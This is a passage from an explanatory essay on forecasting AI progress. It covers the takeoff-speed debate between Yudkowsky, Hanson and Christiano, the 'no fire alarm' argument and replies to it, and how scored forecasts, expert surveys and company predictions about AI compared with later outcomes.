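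The evidence from evolution is fairly weak, since changes that are easy for natural selection may not be easy for programmers. Yudkowsky accepted that his reasoning was informal. He asked each side to write its assumptions as explicit return curves, so that historical facts could rule some of them out. He doubted that such work would ever yield a date.

### Hanson and Christiano expect a visible approach

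Yudkowsky attributed the middle position, combustion, to Robin Hanson, although he noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. They had argued about it at length in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson objected mainly that most progress comes from many small improvements by different people, who sell, copy or steal one another's ideas. Britain, for example, industrialised first, but other countries built factories too. In his view, a single project that started out ahead would therefore have to invent faster than the rest of the world combined, and would gain more by trading with it.

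Hanson also thought that a mind needs a great deal of detailed knowledge and many specialised parts, so no single insight would make a machine better than people at everything. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees and people have similar brains, yet only people have gone to the Moon. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him as saying that this gap "lightly suggests" that general intelligence has a threshold, and that a machine might become far more powerful once the last missing part was in place.

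Hanson expected fast change. His growth modes imply an economy that doubles in months or even weeks. But many firms and countries would share in this growth, and they would see early signs of it in prices, wages and profits.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a different argument that people would see advanced AI coming. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an AI that could transform the world would still transform much of it. Before AI makes the economy grow by 100% a year, a weaker AI should therefore make it grow by perhaps 50%, and Christiano expected years to pass between the two. In a later discussion, he put the probability of a gradual takeoff at about 70%.

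He also answered the argument about chimpanzees by saying that they were much worse at inventing technology than their brains allowed, because evolution had not been selecting them for it. When selection began to favour that ability in our ancestors, the easy gains came quickly. AI companies constantly select their systems for usefulness, so they should leave fewer easy gains to be made all at once.

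People outside the debate would not call Christiano's forecast slow. In his test, world output doubles in four years, which means growth of 19% a year. The world economy has recently grown at about 3% a year, which doubles output in 23 years. According to a comparison by AI Impacts, Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years, so Christiano's slow takeoff is moderate in Bostrom's terms. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* says that Christiano's slow takeoff is still much faster than any mainstream view, and that settling the argument would change little about what safety researchers should do.

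Steady technical progress might not give economists much warning either. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a larger part that it doesn't. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and triples every year while everything else grows at 3%.

| Year | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 6 | 37% |
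| 8 | 129% |

The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, but total national output looks almost normal for three years and then doubles in the eighth. A government that watched only national output would have about four years between the first unusual figure and the first doubling. One that watched the AI industry could see the trend from the start, but would have to guess whether the tripling would last.

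Yudkowsky and Christiano resumed the dispute in September 2021, in online conversations that MIRI published. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Yudkowsky's reply that progress can look gradual in retrospect, once people know what to plot, but not at the time. This is a good point about warning, and it holds even if progress never jumps.

### "There's no fire alarm"

Yudkowsky had developed that point four years earlier in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which starts from an experiment that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors sat with them and ignored it, only 10% did. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it, even when they had begun to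 cough.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, so they act calm while they check how others are reacting, and they see others acting calm too. In his view, a fire alarm helps mainly by making it acceptable to leave. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. He argued that no event would ever do this for AGI, and that although there would be signs it was coming, people would always be able to dispute them.

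Yudkowsky's historical examples are of experts close to the work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Yudkowsky reasoned that if these men couldn't tell, outsiders had even less chance, because the date depends on what the best-informed team knows. People also said "fifty years" when the answer really was fifty years. They say it when they feel they don't know how to do something, and that feeling is much the same whether success is two years away or fifty.

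The fission example can support the opposite conclusion. Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. When the physicist Isidor Rabi heard Fermi's estimate of 10%, he objected that 10% was not a remote possibility if they might die of it. A few people acted more than three years before the reactor worked, even though the evidence was ambiguous and the leading expert was doubtful. Yudkowsky also chose cases in which success came earlier than experts expected. The record of AI up to 2017 contained many more experts who had expected success too soon.

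Yudkowsky then asked why researchers felt sure that AGI was far off. Many said that getting anything to work was extremely hard. He replied that this is always true at the frontier, because companies don't pay experts to do easy things. By his estimate, a graduate student in 2017 could do in a week most of what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years earlier. He argued that researchers who judged the distance to AGI by how hard current tools were to use were ignoring how much those tools would improve.

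He suspected that many had no model of future progress at all. At a conference, he asked a panel of eminent researchers, who had agreed that AGI was very distant, to name the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, he got two answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored between 50% and 60%, and within months a paper reported up to 70%. The Winograd forecast held for its two years, but programs reached about 90% before the end of 2019. The forecast about dishes held for much longer.

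The third piece of evidence was a survey of 352 AI researchers. One group, asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, gave a 50% chance of it within 121 years. Another group, asked about every task instead, gave the same chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the researchers had little basis for their answers. A reader commented on the essay that the first group had just estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, each harder than the last, and may have felt bound to put "all occupations" later still. If so, the questionnaire's design caused part of the gap.

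Even an impressive result is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. People are unsure how much intelligence each task needs, so the first tasks that machines master tend to be those that needed less than everyone thought. Yudkowsky said that researchers learned more about chess than about progress in AI from Deep Blue's victory in 1997. Leading researchers had said they would be convinced that AGI was near only once they saw how to build it, found their work getting easy, or talked to a machine that seemed clever in ways they couldn't explain. By then, he argued, it would be too late to prepare. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his conclusion that people must either act without an alarm or, in the average case, not act until it is "essentially over".

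Events have mostly supported him on this point. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving as things people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI. Machines have since done all of them, and none convinced everyone that AGI was imminent.

### Grace replies that fires don't have one either

Katja Grace of AI Impacts agreed that people hide their fear but disputed that they wait for an alarm. Grace (2021) found that people often stay where they are when an actual fire alarm sounds. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a person surrounded by calm actors stayed seated even while an alarm rang. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in 1979, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving.

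Grace thought people who do leave have more ordinary reasons. An alarm wakes those who are asleep, makes an unbearable noise, signals that somebody in authority will be annoyed if they stay, and gives nervous people an excuse to leave. Researchers could get most of these effects for AI without one decisive event, because each surprising new program, or survey in which colleagues admit to being worried, makes caution slightly less embarrassing.

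She also listed risks that people had acted on without an alarm. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to restrict experiments on recombinant DNA after a few of them raised concerns, despite objections from others. Several countries banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer after a 1976 scientific report, which was produced because a smaller group was already worried. Concern about the climate and COVID-19 also spread unevenly, with much argument. In each case, a few people risked looking foolish and made it easier for others to follow.

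In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Beyond fire alarms*, one reader replied that even if natural alarms are rare, their absence can still be a serious problem, because nothing then establishes that everyone knows about the danger. The disagreement is largely about time. Concern about the ozone layer took more than a decade to produce an international treaty, which was quick enough for that danger. The same process might be too slow if a capable AI arrived two years after the first good evidence.

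Grace's account has fitted later events fairly well. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. No single invention had settled whether AI posed such a risk, but the signatures made the question much less embarrassing to raise. Grace had written that an announcement by Stephen Hawking was more like a fire alarm than any technical result was, because people build fire alarms to warn others. She suggested writing cautious rules well in advance, when people can propose them without looking frightened.

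### Go

Yudkowsky considered progress at the board game Go the best candidate for an early but inconclusive sign that human-level machine intelligence was coming. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 30 in chess, so Deep Blue's method of searching through possible moves would not work. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* that a machine might need another ten years to beat a top player without a head start. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

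The apparent jump from no wins against professionals to supremacy in five months is based only on even games. Weaker Go players start with extra stones on the board, and a program had beaten a professional with nine extra stones in 2008. Another won with four in 2012. A straight line through these results reaches an even game in about 2015. But programs still started with four stones in 2013 and 2014, so anyone who looked at the latest results would have thought progress had stalled. Yudkowsky described this situation, in which a trend is easy to draw afterwards.

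Extra hardware explains a good deal of the jump. DeepMind's paper in *Nature* rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo had 3,140 points when it ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, 2,890 with eight graphics chips, and 2,181 with one. Crazy Stone had 1,929, so the single-chip version lost about four fifths of the largest version's lead.

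This probably overstates the part that hardware played. The 176 graphics chips were useful only with the new method, since Crazy Stone had no neural networks to run on them. AlphaGo did need more than one chip, because its networks would otherwise have been too slow to guide its search properly. DeepMind also kept improving the method. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing itself, ran on four of Google's own AI chips and won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

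Yudkowsky concluded that existing techniques went further towards general ability than he had thought, because AlphaGo's parts were much less specific to one game than Deep Blue's. He also took AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson, since a small team had beaten the accumulated knowledge of human players with a fairly simple design. Hanson replied that Go is a single narrow task, and that doing well at it is little evidence of how much knowledge a general mind needs. Coulom's estimate was about eight years too late, which supports the claim that experts can be surprised. But Go is only one game, and Simon and Newell's prediction for chess was thirty years too early.

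### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' study of 38 past trends gives a larger sample. According to the Future of Life Institute, the group undertook it because algorithms don't need factories, so AI could in principle advance as quickly as someone can have a lucky idea.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts the jumps. The team extended each earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential, and Grace called a jump robust only if it was clearly outside any plausible extension, which she decided by judgment. Apart from the ten robust jumps of more than a century, she found five of between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of trends too noisy or too short to prove much. These are six of the ten largest:

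| Event | Best before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Structures 13 metres high | 62.5 metres |
| Transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Over a week for a short message, by ship | Hours |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | The fastest passenger liners | About four times as fast |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosives about twice as powerful as TNT | About 4,500 times as powerful |
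| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | 14 hours from Moscow to New York | 24 minutes |
| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Superconduction at about 30 degrees above absolute zero | Over 90 degrees |

About a third of the trends contained at least one large robust jump. Such jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in the study, but each trend had only about a 0.1% chance of one in a given year, or 5% over fifty years. Even that is probably too high for a typical technology, because the team had looked for trends with jumps in them.

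Counting small and doubtful cases, features of a product, such as the size of a ship, also had more discontinuities per trend (4.6) than all other measures (0.7). Builders can make one enormous ship if they are willing to lose money on it, as the owners of the Great Eastern did. Neither of the two AI trends jumped. Progress in chess was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out on the graph. However, two trends are a very small sample, and they did not include Go.

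Some of the jumps were predictable from measurements that people interested in the speed records had no reason to watch. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. A missile that coasts across an ocean has to travel at thousands of miles an hour, so anyone who followed the range of rockets in the early 1950s could have predicted that the record would leap once they could reach that far.

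Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace thought that someone who sees a jump should therefore expect further fast progress, though she had made the comparison quickly and wanted somebody to check it. With superconductors, there was even a little warning before the jump. The first of the new ceramics, in 1986, was not far above the old trend, but it worked at about the highest temperature that physicists believed possible. The jump to 90 degrees came the following year.

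## 2021 to 2026: forecasts of AI progress are scored

Wilbur Wright expected flight to take longer than it did, while Simon and Newell expected thinking machines too soon. People remember these forecasts because they failed, so a collection of them can't show how often experts are wrong or whether they usually predict too early or too late. Starting in 2021, several groups asked forecasters for numerical predictions about AI, with fixed dates and rules for judging the outcomes. Enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with the results.

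### Steinhardt's four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests, by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, competed for $5,000 on each benchmark. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt compared the forecasts for June 2022 with the actual scores.

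| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters had also assigned probabilities to a range of scores, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell far into the upper tail. They were too optimistic only about altered images, which test a system's robustness rather than its capability.

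Lack of effort doesn't explain the error. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. By June 2022, the actual score had already reached about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Hypermind's software did limit how wide a range forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought his range might have included the MMLU result without the limit, but the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile.

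These forecasters, too, expected progress to speed up, unlike people who take Kurzweil's intuitive linear view. The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and they expected it almost to double within a year and to pass 50% by 2025. Adding the first year's expected gain again each year would have given only about 30% by then. Steinhardt himself had found their figure for 2025 surprisingly high, but AI systems reached it three years early.

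The size of the forecasters' error was also partly due to luck. Google published the 50.3% result, from a language model called Minerva, on the day the contest ended. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecasters would have been too optimistic about MATH if the contest had ended a day earlier.

Forecasters did much better the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023, which he scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH record reached 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was moderately above his median. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, did about as well. But Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two models that already existed at the time would have given 74.2%.

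In 2022 Steinhardt suspected that the typical AI researcher would have done even worse than Hypermind's forecasters, because one had told his group that the MATH benchmark was pointless when it was so far beyond what any model could do. A year later he found that experts who wrote down formal predictions did rather well. He suggested that experts think harder about a prediction that will be scored than about an offhand remark, though those who volunteer to be scored may also be better forecasters than the rest. If he is right about the effort, experts forecast better than the offhand remarks Yudkowsky collected would suggest.

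### A gold medal at 2.3%

The largest test so far began in the summer of 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, most of whom were not specialists. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those 38 concerned what AI systems would achieve, and the table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened.

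| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an AI system had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. That was enough for a gold medal. In 2022 the median specialist expected this to happen in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035.

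Superforecasters usually do well by starting from how often similar things have happened and changing their minds in small steps. On AI, this made them slower to update than the specialists. Steinhardt noticed that in the first round of the tournament they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50%. Some had probably not heard of Minerva, in which case they lacked information rather than being misled by intuition.

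The same people were far too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was about 0.01 million. The participants therefore did not underestimate technology in general. A laboratory can release a better language model as soon as it has trained one, whereas hydrogen and carbon capture need new plants that somebody has to finance and build.

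Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did worse than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Asking when something will happen also produces a biased early sample. The median dates in the Olympiad forecasts were 2030 and 2035, so by 2025 they could look badly wrong only if the medal came early. If AI had progressed more slowly than the participants expected, those dates would still lie ahead and nobody could yet have called them too optimistic. The low probabilities for 2025 are still a real error, but forecasts that overestimated progress may take longer to be proved wrong.

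### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began to question a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, every few months. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) includes a forecast that soon looked too low, for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of problems from programming contests. When researchers introduced the benchmark in 2025, no model could solve any of the hard problems. The median expert expected the best score to reach 14% by the end of 2026, but one model had already scored 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets. The sets vary in difficulty, so this result isn't conclusive, but it suggests that experts were still underestimating progress on this kind of test after four years of being surprised by it. Some panelists expected much higher scores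 than the median forecast. The most optimistic quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030.

Forecasters who follow AI closely have made similar errors. The blog post *Hurtling through 2026*, on Planned Obsolescence (2026), reviews predictions its author made in January. By early March, her forecast for METR's time horizon already looked clearly too low. She had also predicted that no AI system would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In the summer she decided that this prediction had failed, but on closer inspection the case was less clear.

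The panel is much more cautious about AI as a whole than these results might suggest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so someone can expect fast progress on programming contests and still think AGI is decades away.

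The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. For example, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. The heads of the leading AI companies expect considerably more progress than the median expert. On the benchmarks scored so far, groups that expected more progress were more accurate. But nobody has scored forecasts of working hours or AGI yet, and the company heads have a poor record on some other questions.

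### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, using almost identical questions, so the results show how researchers' expectations have changed. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A second version replaces tasks with occupations. Both are about what is feasible, not what firms have adopted. The table gives the years in which the combined forecasts reach a 50% probability.

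| Survey taken | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first three rows are from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and Portfolio reports its dates. (Some accounts, Portfolio's among them, give 2059 for 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first announced that figure, and the later paper has 2060.)

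In eight years, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved 19 years earlier, and the time remaining fell from 45 years to 18. Nearly all of the change came after the summer of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, between the second survey and the third.

We would expect this pattern from people who draw straight lines through exponential growth, like the forecaster in the twenty-year example whose date kept moving earlier. One large surprise in late 2022, followed by more good results, would produce the same series. A good forecaster who knew that the next revision would probably be earlier would revise now, but respondents in 2022 couldn't have known that, since the date had barely moved in six years.

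Forecasts for particular tasks don't show the same trend. Grace and colleagues found that, of the 18 tasks in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the predicted date had moved earlier for three and later for 15. Predictions for truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants also moved later. Some of these dates could only move later, because AI Impacts kept asking about tasks even if machines could already do them, and respondents asked how many years a task would take couldn't give a date in the past. This may explain part of the delay for written tasks, but automating truck driving and surgery had clearly gone more slowly than researchers expected.

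*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the results of the 2016 survey, whose respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to write a good high-school essay by 2026. ChatGPT could do this by the end of 2022. The respondents also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but no robot did so that year.

The respondents now expect machines that can do everything to arrive sooner, but they have changed their minds much less about how quickly Good's intelligence explosion would follow. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance of this happening within thirty years.

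### How the wording changes the date

The two columns of the table are hard to reconcile. In the latest survey, the researchers put the date when machines can do every occupation 56 years after the date when they can do every task better and more cheaply. In the 2022 survey, the gap was 104 years. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too.

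The order of the questions may partly explain the gap, as a reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested about the 2016 survey. Just before the question about all occupations, respondents have to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which reminds them how hard some jobs are. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the gap.

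A smaller change of wording also has a large effect. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of success to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance of success within ten, twenty and fifty years. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 34. People may take the years named in a question as a hint about what answer is sensible.

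The effect of wording is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But AI Impacts used both wordings in each survey, so the difference between them shouldn't produce a change over time. Even the later of the two 2023 answers was earlier than the combined 2022 answer. The surveys are therefore decent evidence that researchers' expectations moved a long way, but poor evidence for any particular arrival year. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, advises readers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

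Survey results could also depend on who responds. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about AI. AI Impacts tries to limit this by writing to every author it can find from six leading conferences and journals, keeping the invitation vague and paying people to answer. In 2023, 15% responded. The December 2024 survey had a 10% response rate, and it probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research. Those people tend to expect advanced AI sooner, so having too few of them would make the survey's forecast dates too late.

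*Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* announced that the average expert on the institute's panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would write prizewinning novels and complete years of research in days. A reader objected that the question had instead asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the closest match to events. One of the three scenarios could be the closest match without coming true. The institute corrected its account.

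### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had helped design AlexNet, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that neural networks would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten.

The five years in Hinton's forecast ended in 2021, and the ten end this year. In many tests, programs now match radiologists at finding particular abnormalities, and American regulators have approved hundreds of them. But a program trained to find bleeding in the brain doesn't look for everything else a radiologist would notice, and many programs do worse on scans from hospitals they were not trained on. Radiologists also advise other doctors, decide which scan a patient needs and carry legal responsibility for the report. A medical student who took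 Hinton's advice would have given up a well-paid career in a profession that is short of staff. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in the field, about 1,200. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the analysis of images.

Car companies did worse. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the taxi firm Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. Ford promised that a car without a steering wheel would be in commercial use in 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021, and Ford's partner in the project closed in 2022. In June 2025 Tesla first carried paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The service covered part of Austin, and an employee rode in the front passenger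 seat.

These statements came from people who were selling cars and shares, gave no probabilities, and lost no prize money if they were wrong. They are weaker evidence about human judgment than the tournament's forecasts, but they influenced public and investor expectations far more.

Forecasters on Metaculus, who have no product to sell, have also pushed their dates back. In November 2025 their median date for "weakly general AI" was in 2027. By late July 2026 it had moved to August 2028, so the expected wait was longer than it had been eight months earlier. The definition may be part of the reason. A single system has to pass a kind of Turing test, solve Winograd schemas, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than a hundred hours of play. Language models met the mathematics requirement years ago, but nobody has much reason to build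 one system for the whole list and have it tested. The delay is also small compared with the earlier shift in the median, which was around 2040 at the beginning of 2022.

Predictions about the coming year often fail too. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* grades the forecasts made in that annual review of the field. Of the 69 made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 did not. Most were for events expected within about a year, so a miss usually means that the event didn't happen in time. But the writers choose forecasts that are interesting enough to print, and safer ones would have scored better without showing more foresight.

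### Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, thought in 2018 that people were greatly overestimating AI. On 1 January that year he published predictions, with dates, about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and promised to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year.

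The list has held up well against the companies' promises. Brooks expected no lab to demonstrate a robot that could find its way around an ordinary cluttered home before 2026, and no company to sell one before 2030. He also expected researchers to agree between 2023 and 2027 on the next big thing in AI after deep learning, and he later said it was the technology behind ChatGPT.

His most doubtful prediction was that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any starting point and destination, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo opened a service of this kind to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks emphasises that remote staff still help cars that get stuck, so the service isn't fully driverless in his sense. Most passengers would probably call it driverless anyway, which would make his date eight years too late.

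A prediction that something won't happen before a certain year is wrong only if it happens sooner. The prediction is correct whether the event comes one year after that or fifty. Brooks's record is therefore good evidence that the companies were too optimistic, but not that his own dates are accurate.

### Who erred in which direction

The errors depend on the kind of question more than on the kind of forecaster.

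| Forecasters | Question | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | Mathematics and exam benchmarks | Expected too little |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Recognising altered images | Expected slightly too much |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI benchmarks and the Olympiad | Expected far too little |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI benchmarks and the Olympiad | Expected too little |
| AI researchers, 2016 | School essays | Expected them about four years late |
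| AI researchers, 2016 | Folding laundry | Expected it too early |
| Hinton, 2016 | Replacing radiologists | Expected it too early |
| Car companies, 2016 to 2019 | Driverless taxis | Expected them many years too early |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis in a limited area | Expected them too late, on an ordinary reading |

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve at written tests with definite answers, and overestimated how soon machines would work in the physical world or take over a whole job. These errors are compatible because a program can pass an exam meant to predict job performance long before anyone lets it do the job.

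The way researchers choose benchmarks also limits what the benchmark forecasts can show. Researchers choose tests that can be marked automatically, and systems are easiest to train on such tasks because the computer can tell at once whether an answer is right. They also prefer tests that current systems fail but might soon pass. MATH, for example, had plenty of room for improvement when Steinhardt chose it. A sample of such tests will therefore show faster progress than a sample of everything people want done.

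It is also hard to tell from a benchmark gain how much more useful a model has become. MATH scores rose sevenfold in a year, but Minerva did not make its users seven times as good at mathematics. A mathematician who commented on Steinhardt's first post knew an assistant professor who could not win an Olympiad gold medal. The job evidently doesn't require that ability, and finding a good problem and spending two years on it is very different from solving six set problems in nine hours.

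Underestimation has extended beyond test scores to revenue. The AI Digest survey asked people at the start of 2025 to predict the year's AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the survey roughly tracks the view of the future in AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. One participant expected the annualised revenue of the leading AI companies to grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but the organisers' figure for the end of the year was about $30.5 billion. The starting figure may have been too low. If revenue began at $6.4 billion, as another count suggests, the same growth rate would have brought it to about $24 billion, still below the organisers' figure. Software can spread much faster than driverless taxis because customers can subscribe to it on the day it appears.

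There were fewer separate surprises than it seems, because one cause can settle many questions at once. If the tournament's four AI questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four results. But better language models improved all four. If a single development had decided all four, the chance could have been as high as the smallest of the four probabilities, 2.3%, or one in 43, which would make the error embarrassing but not extraordinary. Steinhardt's contest and the tournament also both included MATH and MMLU, so the two studies are partly the same evidence.

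The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions settled so far and their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI, so a good record on these questions doesn't tell us whom to believe about the more distant future. The next group of questions closes in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

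## 2024 to 2026: task length, benchmark jumps and AI that speeds up AI research

Moravec and Kurzweil forecast machine intelligence from the price of computing because nobody could plot intelligence itself. An influential 2024 essay still relied mainly on computing power, though it also counted improvements in software. In 2025 METR published a chart of what AI systems could do, and many arguments about the speed of AI have since been about it.

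### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on keeping AI systems much smarter than people in line with human intentions, until the company fired him in April 2024. He says he asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and OpenAI treated this as a leak. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he then founded an investment fund for AGI and launched it alongside "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead", a 165-page essay published in June 2024.

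Aschenbrenner (2024) based the forecast in his first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, on counting orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. He tracked the growth in the computation AI companies used to train each new model and the improvement in algorithms, which got the same result from less computation. A tenfold gain in efficiency has the same effect as ten times as many chips, so he added the OOMs from both trends and called the total effective compute.

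The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's seminar abstract *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) puts each trend at about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. Together, the two trends multiply effective compute by about ten every year, or 10,000 in four years.

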